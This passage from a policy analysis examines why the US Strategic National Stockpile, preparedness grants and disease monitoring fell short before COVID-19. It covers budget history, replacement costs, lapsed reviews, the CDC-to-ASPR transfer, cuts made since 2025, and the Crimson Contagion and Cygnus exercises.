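| 2019 | 610 | 639 |
| 2020 | 705 | 729 |
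| 2022 | 845 | 790 |

Adjusted for inflation, the stockpile's budget did not return to its 2010 level until fiscal year 2020, which began three months before the first American COVID-19 cases. In fiscal year 2019 it was still about 12 percent below its 2010 level. The budget did grow before the pandemic if measured from 2013, its lowest point.

In 2011, after the emergency H1N1 money had run out, the Obama administration asked Congress to raise the stockpile's budget to $655 million for fiscal year 2012. Congress cut it instead, according to an account by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. Republicans had won the House in 2010 on a promise to cut spending, and the fight over the federal debt limit in the summer of 2011 produced the Budget Control Act, which capped spending and threatened automatic cuts. The House bill included $522.5 million for the stockpile and the Senate version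 $561 million. Congress settled on $534 million, $121 million less than the request and about 10 percent less than the year before.

Nicole Lurie, who headed HHS's preparedness arm at the time, told ProPublica that the administration had seen the need to replenish the stockpile but that the Republican House had refused. The request was certainly a priority, since the CDC budget summary lists the stockpile among its key increases in a year when the agency's core budget was to fall by about $580 million from its 2010 level. But the request may not have been for masks. CIDRAP's *Proposed budget trims preparedness funds, boosts FDA* reported that the extra $59.3 million was to replace expiring countermeasures in high-priority categories and pay for storage and management. Even if Congress had granted the full amount, much of it would probably have gone to drugs and vaccines.

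The administration then lowered its own request to $486 million for fiscal year 2013, nearly $48 million less than Congress had just provided, explaining that "the current fiscal climate necessitates scaling back". At a hearing, Denny Rehberg, the Republican who had written the lower House figure, asked how such a large cut could not affect preparedness. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, answered that CDC would give priority to replacing expired smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments. A year later the administration again proposed less than the 2012 level, this time warning that fewer people might get treatment in an influenza pandemic.

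When ProPublica called him in 2020, Rehberg defended the cut by saying that there are always more needs than taxpayers can fund and that nobody could have predicted this one. His first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept because the state health officials had asked for masks a year before the cut. ProPublica calculated that holding the budget at its 2010 level until the end of the Obama administration would have given the stockpile $321 million more. In 2011, Congress had given the stockpile less than the White House requested, but under President Trump it gave more than requested every year, a combined $1.93 billion against requests of $1.77 billion.

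Congress could fund the administration's request in full and still leave the stockpile short of what it needed, though. CDC officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that, while CDC ran the stockpile, they could not ask for more without taking money from other CDC programmes. Officials at ASPR, HHS's preparedness arm, told GAO that the request did not always reflect the stockpile's needs, because it had to fit the department's other needs and the president's priorities. In its fiscal year 2019 budget papers, HHS told Congress that the amount it was asking for would not buy everything on the recommended list.

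The stockpile's duties had also grown since its first years, when it received about $51 million annually. It added influenza drugs in 2003 and portable medical stations in 2004, and later emergencies brought more supplies to store and replace. In 2013 two HHS advisory bodies warned that the stockpile faced "unfunded requirements" and that the gap would widen. One ASPR official told GAO that reaching every recommended quantity would take billions of dollars more each year, but ASPR had never worked out the full cost, so members of Congress could not know how large the shortfall was.

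The stockpile was underfunded, but that alone cannot explain the missing masks. The whole 2006 plan, including ventilators, cost $162 million, about a third of the regular appropriation for 2013, the leanest year. Prices may have risen since the 2006 plan, and masks need warehouse space, but the agency could still have replaced the 85 million respirators over several years within its existing budget by spending less on something else.

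### Anthrax, smallpox and four products from one maker

Most of the stockpile money went to protection against anthrax and smallpox. GAO found that HHS committed about $4.8 billion to countermeasures for the stockpile from fiscal year 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion, about three-quarters of the total, was for those two diseases. This included $1.7 billion for four products from a single manufacturer.

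About $6 million, or roughly 0.1 percent, went to protective equipment. GAO counted only purchases of $1 million or more and found none for protective equipment between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, so the $6 million must date from fiscal year 2020 or 2021. CBS News reported that HHS added $170 million for new smallpox vaccines and $169 million for anthrax drugs in autumn 2019; either amount would have paid for the entire 2006 plan.

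Trump's 2020 campaign said that the Obama administration "literally did not refill the stockpile", and for N95s that was correct. But Trump had been in office for three years by then, and GAO's figures show no large purchase of protective equipment under either president from fiscal year 2015 until just before the pandemic. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had advised the Bush, Obama and Trump administrations, told CBS News that none of them had worked to build up the stockpile.

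Officials bought anthrax and smallpox products partly because the government had treated both threats as priorities for many years. Approved products also existed for both, whereas many countermeasures for other threats were still in development. Large stocks then led to large repeat orders because the products expire. A smallpox antiviral pill lasts seven years from manufacture, and an anthrax vaccine lasts four. The Food and Drug Administration can sometimes extend an expiry date after testing, but the products must still be replaced eventually.

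The makers also have hardly any other customers. Hospitals do not order anthrax vaccine, and the manufacturer of the four products told investors that the US government was its principal buyer. If the government stops ordering, the production line may close, and restarting it could take longer than an emergency allows. In its 2016 review of the stockpile, PHEMCE, the group of agencies that advises on its contents, named five products to buy partly to keep them in production, four of them from this manufacturer. But a company without competitors can charge more, and the government can hardly stop buying from it.

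Hospitals, builders and painters, by contrast, buy masks regularly, so the stockpile bought fewer of them. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that the stockpile generally prioritized products that were not sold commercially, and that PHEMCE considered commercial availability in its advice. Greg Burel, who directed the stockpile until shortly before the pandemic, testified in 2020 that without more money PHEMCE had recommended against buying goods such as protective equipment, so that the stockpile could focus on items nobody could get quickly in a crisis.

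The rule makes sense on its own terms. Federal money adds more when it buys smallpox vaccine, which may not be available elsewhere, than when it buys masks that hospitals could have bought anyway. The government also used the smallpox stock during the 2022 mpox outbreak. The rule works in a hurricane or a local outbreak too, because suppliers elsewhere have plenty to sell. During the Ebola scare of 2014, CDC helped hospitals calculate how much protective equipment they needed, and HHS judged in a plan two years later that this approach had gone well.

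Relying on the market for emergency supplies fails when every buyer needs the same thing at once. By 2020 American hospitals and mask manufacturers both worked just-in-time, the states had almost no reserves, and much of the production was abroad. These buyers were all counting on the same market as the stockpile. Some hospitals ended up buying protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons. HHS had been told of the danger. Official reviews after H1N1 and Ebola had stressed the need for domestic manufacturing, as had the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise.

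In a fuller defence of the decision, Lurie told CBS News that the department had wanted to develop better reusable masks and stockpile those rather than restock disposable N95s. It paid for three research projects, which continued under Trump. Meanwhile, it had procedures for surveying the national mask supply and increasing production at the first sign of trouble. The plan was defensible. In Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables*, an official at the federal laboratory for protective equipment called the number of disposable respirators a pandemic would require "astronomical". The veterans' health system bought 180,000 reusable ones.

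But the plan depended on ordering early. Lurie said the right time to order for COVID-19 was late December 2019 or early January 2020, but HHS didn't announce its order for 500 million N95s until March. The new masks had not reached the stockpile in useful numbers either. Because the government had chosen to hold few respirators, it needed to decide quickly at the start of an outbreak. That depended more on coordination than on supplies, and the coordinating staff had been weakened too.

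### The replacement arithmetic

Expiring goods put a steady charge on the stockpile's budget, and its size is easy to estimate. Suppose a stock is worth V dollars and its contents last L years on average. Keeping the stock at the same size means replacing a fraction 1/L of it each year, at a cost of V/L. Before the pandemic the stockpile held about $8 billion of goods, by the Congressional Research Service figure. If these lasted ten years on average, an assumption made only for illustration, upkeep would cost

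$8 billion / 10 = $800 million a year.

The regular appropriation for fiscal year 2020 was $705 million, $95 million less than upkeep alone would have cost.

The yearly cost of upkeep depends heavily on how long supplies are assumed to last. It would be about $1.14 billion if everything expired after seven years, like the smallpox pill, and $2 billion if everything expired after four, like the anthrax vaccine. Extending the lifetime from ten years to twelve would cut the yearly cost from $800 million to about $670 million, so testing old stock to extend its dates is one of the cheapest steps the government can take.

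The stockpile also has to pay for warehouses, security, transport and staff. In recent years these took about a third of its spending, according to GAO. If B is the annual budget and F the fixed costs, the money left for new items is

B − F − V/L.

A budget of $705 million, with a third going to fixed costs, leaves $470 million for goods, which is $330 million less than the $800 million needed for upkeep. With such a shortfall, either some products expire without replacement or another budget pays for them, and both happened. PHEMCE's reviews proposed reducing the stock of anthrax vaccine to save money, and in 2015 they proposed cutting anthrax antibiotics as well. Project BioShield, a separate fund for countermeasures without a commercial market, bought some products that the stockpile could not afford. Congress at first financed this fund ten years in advance.

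BioShield also made the problem worse. Its money, managed by HHS's development branch BARDA, typically paid for the first purchase of a new drug or vaccine, and the stockpile generally had to pay for later replacements. Every new product therefore raised V and the yearly cost, but nobody was required to give the stockpile the extra money. Burel told the National Academies workshop in 2016 that the inventory had grown from $6 billion to more than $7 billion, largely because of such products. Assuming the same illustrative lifetime, an extra $1 billion of goods adds $100 million a year in upkeep. Burel praised the products but warned that the investment would be squandered unless someone kept replacing them.

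An official estimate suggests that the illustration is roughly right. For fiscal year 2022, HHS published a "professional judgment", an estimate of what a programme would need if it did not have to compete with others for funding. It put the stockpile's needs at $1.8 billion, including $672 million for new products arriving from BARDA. That leaves about $1.1 billion for maintaining existing stock, though this included COVID-19 supplies by then, so the figure does not reflect the older stock alone. Congress appropriated $845 million. In December 2019, HHS had projected that countermeasures against anthrax and smallpox alone would cost $1.04 billion in 2022 (Kuiken and Gottron).

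Stockpile officials told GAO that for many years they had spent much of their appropriation maintaining existing stock, which left little for additions. By the 2010s, replacing the lost N95s was in effect an addition, because the emergency money that bought them had never become part of the regular budget. When smallpox vaccine expired, in contrast, it left a visible gap in something the stockpile had long held, and a manufacturer was waiting for the order.

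Cost is a weaker excuse than it seems, however. Maintaining the stock in the $162 million plan of 2006, assuming the same ten-year lifetime, would have cost about $16 million a year, or some 2 percent of the 2020 appropriation. Three hundred million respirators would have cost more, but still far less than the four products from one manufacturer, which averaged over $240 million a year. HHS could have paid for the masks by stocking slightly less of other products, but it judged those products more important. Given what a smallpox attack might do, that judgement was not obviously wrong at the time.

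Congress has since repeated the pattern on a larger scale. HHS used COVID-19 relief money to buy $6.1 billion of supplies for the stockpile, including 626 million N95s by February 2022. If the supplies last ten years, replacing them as they expire would add about $610 million a year to the stockpile's costs. One official told GAO that maintaining 160,000 ventilators was expensive in itself, and another said that only two people in their branch were experts in protective equipment.

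Selling masks to hospitals before they expire would make the buyers pay for most of the replacement. But according to ASPR, the stockpile had no legal authority to sell its goods, and in 2022 it was asking Congress for that power. The government can get a similar effect by contracting with a supplier to store the goods and rotate them through its normal sales. HHS ended all such contracts in 2017, saying they cost too much or did little for preparedness, and signed new ones during the pandemic. Such contracts don't suit all goods. For some antibiotics, the government wants to hold more than the commercial market could use before the expiry date, and ASPR officials said that for cheap, long-lasting goods such as masks, paying a vendor to rotate them usually costs more than storing them.

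### The reviews nobody was assigned to do

The stockpile could not afford everything, but until 2017 it had a good way to choose what to hold. PHEMCE's agencies reviewed its contents each year in five stages, which an ASPR official described to the National Academies workshop. The stockpile's staff reported what they held. Teams of specialists in anthrax, influenza and other threats then looked for gaps, a committee compared priorities across all the threats, senior officials settled the recommendations, and a report went to Congress and the White House budget office. The specialists scored each product on how critical it was, how many threats it could counter, how well it worked, how easily the stockpile could maintain it and how readily people could use it.

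In mid-2017 ASPR began to reorganise PHEMCE, partly because officials thought decisions by consensus among so many agencies took too long. ASPR narrowed the group's focus to developing and buying countermeasures, dropping questions such as how to distribute them, and reduced the number of specialist teams that met regularly. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, PHEMCE did not meet from 2018 to 2020.

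The law still required a review every year, but none took place in 2017, 2018 or 2019. ASPR officials told GAO this was because, after the reorganisation, nobody in ASPR was responsible for making sure the reviews happened. No one seems to have decided to stop them. For purchases in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, the stockpile relied on the 2016 review and on direct instructions from the assistant secretary.

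The inspector general concludes that, without current reviews, the stockpile could not identify what it needed before the pandemic and therefore lacked sufficient quantities. The timing makes this doubtful. Reviews guided purchases about three years ahead, because federal budgets take that long to prepare. The 2016 review, finished in May 2017, was for fiscal year 2019, and the three missing reviews would have been for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Only the first of these could have affected purchases before COVID-19 arrived, and only for a few months.

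There is also little reason to think the missing reviews would have called for masks, since the process had left the respirators unreplaced even when it was working properly. PHEMCE's recommendations hardly changed from year to year. Most of the recommended quantities were the same in 2015 and 2021, and ASPR said this was deliberate because manufacturers need steady demand. According to the inspector general, the 2016 review focused on anthrax, botulism, nerve agents, smallpox, pandemic influenza and several other threats, and the purchasing plan for 2017 and 2018 did not specifically include protective equipment.

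The lapse also meant that Congress stopped getting the main document showing how far the stockpile fell short of its targets, just when members might have acted on it. During the pandemic, ASPR had to write its 2020 and 2021 reviews without the full group. CDC officials said that their part in these reviews was a formality and that ASPR changed some targets without a clear basis. For three types of countermeasure, ASPR raised the recommended quantity in 2020 and returned it to the 2016 level in 2021. The 2020 review, due in March 2021, reached Congress in April 2022. Most of the details newly required by a 2019 law were missing because ASPR was still following procedures from 2014.

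ASPR restarted PHEMCE in February 2022. By August 2023, it had told the inspector general that the group was meeting routinely and that a new strategy, a multi-year budget and a 2022 preparedness review had gone to Congress. According to Kuiken and Gottron, ASPR officials also acknowledged that the changes made from 2018 to 2020 had not fully achieved their aims and had created new problems.

### The move from CDC to ASPR

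In October 2018, while PHEMCE was idle, HHS moved the stockpile from CDC to ASPR. There was a reasonable case for the move, since ASPR already led the department's emergency work and PHEMCE, so one organisation would now both choose the goods and look after them. The stockpile also stopped competing with CDC's other programmes for money, and its budget rose from $604 million in fiscal year 2018 to $705 million two years later. The transfer may not have caused the increase, because Congress was also relaxing its spending caps in those years.

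The transfer went badly. ASPR told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it had held planning meetings in March and August 2018, but it could not produce any record of them. ASPR's staff also said they had never seen a plan for integrating the stockpile.

Stockpile and ASPR staff were still getting to know each other when COVID-19 arrived. Stockpile staff had to stop work on the response to explain to ASPR colleagues how they allocated protective equipment in a pandemic. They also had to switch between CDC's computer systems, which they still used, and ASPR's. The stockpile had inherited medical equipment from ASPR that was in unsecured locations, and the records for it did not fit easily into the stockpile's inventory system.

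On 19 March 2020, between the first and last of the three mask shipments, the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of the whole response. States that had just learned to send their requests through ASPR's regional coordinators now received conflicting instructions, and some had to give the same information to both agencies. Some deliveries reached state warehouses when nobody was there to receive them.

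The stockpile's unfinished transition used up staff time and disrupted working relationships in the weeks when both were scarcest. It did not create the shortage, since a fully integrated stockpile would have had the same 12.6 million respirators. In August 2023, almost five years after the move, ASPR told the inspector general that the transition was nearly complete.

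## How health staff, grants and outbreak monitoring were cut

State and local staff do most of the work of passing masks from the federal stockpile on to hospitals and testing for new diseases in laboratories. Two annual federal grants pay for much of their preparation. Between the early 2000s and 2019, one grant lost about half of its purchasing power and the other almost two-thirds. Much of the loss came a few percent at a time, so nobody had to defend a single large cut.

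### The two preparedness grants

Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) is CDC's grant to health departments in states, territories and a few large cities. According to GAO, the departments' uses of it during COVID-19 included laboratories, disease surveillance and staff salaries. ASPR's Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) also funds health departments, which pass support on to local coalitions of hospitals, ambulance services and emergency managers. Both grants require recipients to write plans, train staff and hold exercises.

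The table compares each grant's early peak with fiscal year 2019, the last full budget year before the pandemic. The PHEP figures come from *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020). The HPP peak comes from Trust for America's Health (2023), a group that campaigns for public health funding, and the 2019 HPP figure comes from HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019*. The conversion to 2019 dollars uses the consumer price index.

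| Grant | Peak year | Peak ($ million) | Peak in 2019 dollars ($ million) | 2019 ($ million) | Fall | Fall after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEP | 2002 | 940 | 1,336 | 675 | 28% | 49% |
| HPP | 2003 | 515 | 716 | 265 | 49% | 63% |

PHEP's budget lost about half its value over 17 years, which is equivalent to losing 3.9 percent a year (0.961^17 ≈ 0.51). A single 3.9 percent cut is easy to absorb, perhaps by leaving a post vacant or postponing an exercise.

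Inflation caused about half of the grants' loss of purchasing power. Prices rose by about 42 percent between 2002 and 2019, so a grant frozen at $940 million would have bought 30 percent less by 2019 even if Congress had never cut it. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) received $264.555 million in both 2018 and 2019, but with inflation near 2 percent it lost about $5 million in purchasing power. The administration then requested $257.555 million for 2020, according to Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program* (2019). Congress rejected this cut of less than 3 percent and gave the programme a small increase instead.

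Gradual erosion explains the decline in Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) funding better than the decline in Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) funding. Congress cut roughly $100 million from HPP in one step in fiscal year 2014, a visible decision that someone could have fought.

The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* dates PHEP's peak to 2006 and puts the fall at 40 percent. Measuring from the first years after the anthrax letters may exaggerate the decline, because states spent some of that early money on one-time purchases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) describes states setting up laboratories, stockpiling antibiotics and buying chemical detectors. States did not need to build the laboratories again, so some reduction was reasonable.

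The hospital grant was small from the start. Congress first gave hospitals $135 million, while the American Hospital Association estimated in 2003 that they needed more than $11 billion to prepare for an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. That estimate is probably high, because the association represents the hospitals that would have received the money, but even a tenth of it would have been about eight times the first grant. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* adds that as funding shrank, coalitions had less to offer hospital executives in return for taking part.

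The cuts are easier to document than their effect on readiness. CDC and ASPR managed the two grants jointly from 2012, with shared site visits and statewide exercises that tested health departments and hospitals together. Joint management ended in 2019, when ASPR became the sole manager of HPP. The agencies lost another source of information in 2024, when they retired an annual self-assessment in which states rated themselves on 15 public health and four health care capabilities, such as large-scale laboratory testing. Officials told GAO that they wanted to reduce paperwork and that capabilities are difficult to compare between places facing different threats. Those are fair reasons, and states may not be the best judges of their own readiness. But HHS now checks whether a state has completed its required activities, not whether it could handle an epidemic, and a state can keep holding exercises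 after losing the staff it needs to act on them.

### Jobs lost after the 2008 recession

Health departments also depend on state and local taxes, which fell sharply in the recession. Security Magazine reported that 40 states and Washington, D.C. cut their public health funds in a single year, and that 15 states had done so three years running. Federal funds for state and local preparedness also fell, by 27 percent after adjusting for inflation, between fiscal years 2005 and 2011.

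Estimates of the resulting job losses vary with the method. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* cites a loss of more than 51,000 jobs at local health departments since 2008. The figure comes from the National Association of County and City Health Officials, which surveys local departments and extrapolates their answers nationwide. It appears to count layoffs and unfilled vacancies without subtracting later hiring, so it is probably larger than the net fall in staff. In July 2020, the Associated Press and Kaiser Health News used staffing data from state and local health associations to estimate that at least 38,000 state and local jobs had disappeared.

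State health agencies kept losing staff after the economy recovered. Farberman and colleagues report that the agencies had the equivalent of 98,877 full-time staff in 2016 and 91,540 in 2019, a fall of 7 percent. State health officials also expected a quarter of their workforce to be eligible for retirement in 2020.

These figures don't count epidemic staff separately. Health departments also inspect restaurants and run clinics, and some of the lost jobs had little to do with preparedness. But departments reassign people from other work in an emergency, so a department with fewer nurses and inspectors has fewer people to trace contacts or staff a vaccination site.

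### California's mobile hospitals

California lost expensive emergency medical equipment to save relatively little money. In 2006, when avian influenza was in the news and tax revenue was plentiful, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger began a programme that soon cost more than $200 million. It bought three 200-bed hospitals that trucks could carry to a disaster, 2,400 portable ventilators, 50 million N95 respirators and kits for 21,000 extra beds. The federal stockpile held only about a quarter as many respirators in December 2019.

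Governor Jerry Brown took office in 2011 facing a deficit of about $26 billion, and the state stopped paying to store and maintain the equipment. In March 2020, the Los Angeles Times and Reveal, an investigative news organisation, reported that the state had given many of the ventilators to local hospitals and health agencies without money for their upkeep, and had let the respirators expire. It had never used the mobile hospitals. Ending the programme saved at most $5.8 million a year, or less than 3 percent of what the state had spent on it.

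Brown's administration was cutting funding for schools and medical care for the poor at the time, and it would have been hard to protect three unused hospitals from cuts. Some of the donated ventilators may also have done more good in working hospitals than in storage. The state made part of the mistake in 2006, when, like the federal government that year, it bought equipment with a shelf life but did not secure the money to maintain it.

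### Monitoring outbreaks abroad

American monitoring of diseases overseas also shrank before 2020, though people still argue about whether to call the changes cuts. Three changes drew particular attention after COVID-19 appeared: the end of the Ebola emergency money, the withdrawal of CDC staff from China, and the closure of the PREDICT programme.

Congress appropriated $5.4 billion for Ebola in fiscal year 2015. KFF's *The U.S. Response to Ebola* explains that this was emergency money, which did not count towards the limits on ordinary spending. Congress could therefore approve it without taking money from anything else. Part of it paid for CDC to help other countries detect outbreaks.

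In February 2018 The Washington Post reported that CDC, expecting the money to run out in September 2019, planned to scale back this work in 39 of 49 countries. Critics called the plan an 80 percent cut. Officials explained, correctly, that Congress had provided the money for a fixed period. Congress then added regular funding, and CDC did not cut back on that scale. According to Farberman and colleagues, CDC's budget grew in fiscal year 2020 partly because expiring global health security funds were replaced. The planned cut is therefore better evidence that emergency funding is unstable than that monitoring collapsed.

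CDC did cut its staff in China, from 44 people in March 2017 to 14 in March 2020, according to *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020). The number of Americans there working on new disease threats fell from four to zero. *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* (Taylor, 2020) reports that most of the cuts took place in the Beijing office over about two years and describes them as part of a wider withdrawal of American health and science experts.

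Linda Quick, an epidemiologist, advised a programme inside China's disease control agency that trained field epidemiologists. She left in July 2019, months before the pandemic, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. She had learned that the US government would discontinue her post that September, as KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020) reports. The two countries were in a bitter trade dispute, but the CDC said the reason was that China's experts had become capable enough to run a mature training programme without a resident adviser.

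That explanation is plausible for a training post, but it does less to explain why the whole staff fell by more than two-thirds. Greenberg also notes that the White House had not sought money to continue the work. During the 2020 campaign, Joe Biden exaggerated the reduction by saying that Trump had left four of 44 observers in place. He was comparing the entire staff at the start with only the Americans at the end. Greenberg could not establish whether the missing staff would have given an earlier warning. They could have called Chinese colleagues they knew personally, but those colleagues might not have been free to answer.

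PREDICT was a USAID programme that looked for dangerous viruses in wild animals before they spread to people. It began in 2009 and cost about $200 million over ten years. Its teams collected samples from bats, rodents and primates, found around a thousand previously unknown viruses, and trained thousands of people in about 30 countries in Africa and Asia. Fieldwork ended in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan recognised a new pneumonia.

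USAID said that PREDICT had reached the end of its second five-year term and that a successor would build on its work. Dennis Carroll, who had designed the programme, told The New York Times in October 2019 that it was closing because cautious officials no longer supported it. Both accounts may be right, since an agency can let a programme expire without deciding to end it. USAID did not award the contract for the successor until autumn 2020, a gap of about a year, though in April 2020 it gave PREDICT a six-month emergency extension to help with COVID-19.

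Some virologists doubted that finding viruses in animals was useful. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in Nature in 2018 that animals carry far too many viruses for anyone to predict which will cause a pandemic, and that the money would be better spent monitoring people in places where infections cross from animals to humans. On that view, the serious loss in 2019 was the laboratories and trained staff PREDICT supported, not the virus catalogue.

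### The lapsed law and the cuts since 2025

As of early December 2026, Congress has not renewed the main preparedness law, many of whose provisions expired in 2023. Committees in both chambers had passed renewals, but members disagreed over what to include. House committee leaders, for example, considered drug shortages out of scope, according to the Congressional Research Service. A compromise reached in December 2024 was dropped from a spending bill after members of Trump's transition team objected to the bill's size and scope, according to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026).

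Congress has since kept most of the expiring provisions in force through short extensions, the latest of which runs through December 2026 (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, *Ready or Not*, 2026). Members of both parties introduced a new renewal bill on 24 November (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). That left Congress about five weeks to pass it or extend the provisions again.

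The two grants continued without a full renewal. For fiscal year 2026 the White House called HPP wasteful and proposed ending it and having states pay for hospital preparedness. Congress refused and gave HPP $307 million and PHEP $735 million. Both amounts are higher than in 2019, but prices have risen by more than a quarter since then, so both grants buy less than they did before COVID-19.

The years after 2008 are evidence against moving responsibility for preparedness to the states. A recession cuts tax revenue in most states at once, and nearly all of them must balance their budgets, so they tend to reduce preparedness at the same time. The argument for moving it is that states know their own hospitals and might spend more carefully if the money were theirs.

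Appropriations also no longer guarantee that money arrives on time. Healthbeat (2025) reported that states should have received the 2025 hospital grant in July, but HHS did not release most of it until late September. A health department that doesn't know when the money will come may hesitate to fill a vacancy, even if it eventually receives the full amount.

In a larger dispute, HHS announced in March 2025 that it would take back leftover COVID-19 grants because the pandemic had ended. These included about $11.4 billion administered by CDC and another $1 billion for mental health and addiction services. Health departments knew the money was temporary. But about $8.9 billion of it belonged to a programme that also supported routine laboratory work and disease surveillance, so ending it early removed staff and services unrelated to COVID-19. Courts blocked the terminations for the states that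 sued and for the District of Columbia, and McKillop and colleagues report that the litigation was unresolved at the end of 2025.

By 13 May 2026, HHS had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). This total covers all kinds of CDC grants and overlaps with the earlier announcement, so adding the two amounts would count some of the money twice.

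McKillop and colleagues estimate that CDC lost about a quarter of its civilian workforce between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. This was faster than any staff loss in the two decades before COVID-19. Before 2020, staff losses usually followed a slowly shrinking budget, but in 2025 they came even though Congress had kept CDC's main budget nearly level at $9.2 billion. The administration also dissolved much of USAID, which had run PREDICT.

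Congress responded by adding conditions to the 2026 spending law. HHS must follow the detailed funding tables for CDC's programmes, give 60 days' notice before moving any of them to another part of the department, and tell the appropriations committees at least three days before ending a grant. It must also support enough staff to carry out its legal duties, though how many that requires is open to dispute. For fiscal year 2027 the administration has requested $5.5 billion for CDC, about 18 percent less than in 2026 after adjusting for programmes it wants to move elsewhere.

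## Why exercises and warnings did not repair the gaps

Officials had found many of the gaps in exercises before COVID-19 exposed them. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved several federal agencies. But an exercise leads to a repair only if somebody writes down what went wrong, an official or agency takes on the repair with money and a deadline, and somebody else later checks the work. If one of these steps fails, officials will probably find the same gap in the next exercise.

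The table shows where the sequence broke after two large exercises, one British and one American.

| Step | Exercise Cygnus, October 2016 | Crimson Contagion, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 22 lessons | Gaps in authority, money and supplies |
| Owner | A new board of officials | An agency for some recommendations, nobody for others |
| Money | Too little from the first year | Congress would have had to provide it |
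| Deadline | Early 2018, then missed | None for the main gaps |
| Check | The board did not meet for a year | No routine joint tracking by departments |

### Crimson Contagion

HHS ran Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, after three smaller events that year. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the NSC, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations among the participants. In the scenario, tourists caught a new H7N9 influenza in China and flew home with it. The first American case appeared in Chicago, and the exercise began 47 days later. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

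The participants could not agree on who was in charge. Federal plans gave HHS the lead, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. A 2003 presidential directive put the homeland security secretary in charge of domestic incidents, while one from 2016 allowed another department to lead. Some officials thought HHS would run the whole response, while others thought it would run only the medical part and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would handle the rest. States were unsure whether to send their requests to ASPR or CDC. They had no standard form, so they wrote their requests as essays and sent them again when nobody acknowledged them.

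Supplies were the other large problem. The country could not make enough N95 respirators, syringes or needles, and according to the report, foreign governments would keep their stocks for their own citizens. HHS also could not order early, because manufacturing vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion and emergency money from Congress often took more than two months to arrive. The report proposed a $10 billion fund that HHS could use at once.

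Much of this happened within months. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the emergency declaration of March 2020 still said that HHS would keep the lead, less than a week before FEMA took over.

HHS had written its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) by October. Robert Kadlec, who directed the exercise, dated his covering message 9 December, and the final report reached partners in January 2020, as the first American COVID-19 cases were appearing. The inspector general concluded that agencies did not have enough time to act on it. They certainly lacked the time to build factories, but that is a weaker excuse for failing to write a request form or decide who was in charge, since many of the officials concerned had taken part in the exercise and discussed its problems straight afterwards. The warning about foreign supplies also repeated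 one already made in the reviews after H1N1 and Ebola.

Even if the report had come out earlier, it might not have changed much. On domestic production of protective equipment, HHS advised that the department "should consider authorizing the development of a legislative proposal", which would not itself have produced any equipment. Other recommendations on scarce supplies named no agency, and those on authority, money and supplies had no deadlines. The report's handling instructions also restricted it to people who needed to know, and HHS released the full text in September 2020 only after a freedom of information request. Roll Call noted that the lessons did not seem to have made an impression on the administration's most senior officials, even though NSC staff had taken part in the exercise.

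### Exercise Cygnus

Britain followed up its exercise more formally but still left most of the work undone. More than 950 people from government, health services, local agencies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

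*The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the fullest account of what came next. In February 2017 a ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza, which Theresa May, then prime minister, called the greatest risk the country faced. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board started work on the repairs the next month and was supposed to finish by early 2018. But the committee's minutes did not mention the main conclusion of Cygnus, and the board's work plan left out several things the committee had asked for, including more radical ways of controlling transmission.

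The board was soon short of resources. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who headed the government's emergency planning staff, warned that the health department had not committed enough to the programme. The 2018 deadline passed. Planning for a no-deal Brexit then took staff away, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and then not again until 23 January 2020. The ministerial committee that had asked for the board did not meet after February 2017.

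By June 2020 the government had completed 8 of the 22 lessons. Scotland, which kept its own list, had completed 14. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen". A board that does not meet may be worse than no board if it persuades a new minister that the work is being done.

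Former ministers defended the diversion of staff. Oliver Dowden said that no-deal planning had made the government "match fit" for COVID-19 because it had recruited about 15,000 people who could move to the pandemic response. Other witnesses said the planning had improved officials' knowledge of supply chains and increased stocks of critical medicines. Hallett reports these benefits but concludes that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Hammond's warning supports that conclusion because it came more than a year before the board's long gap between meetings.

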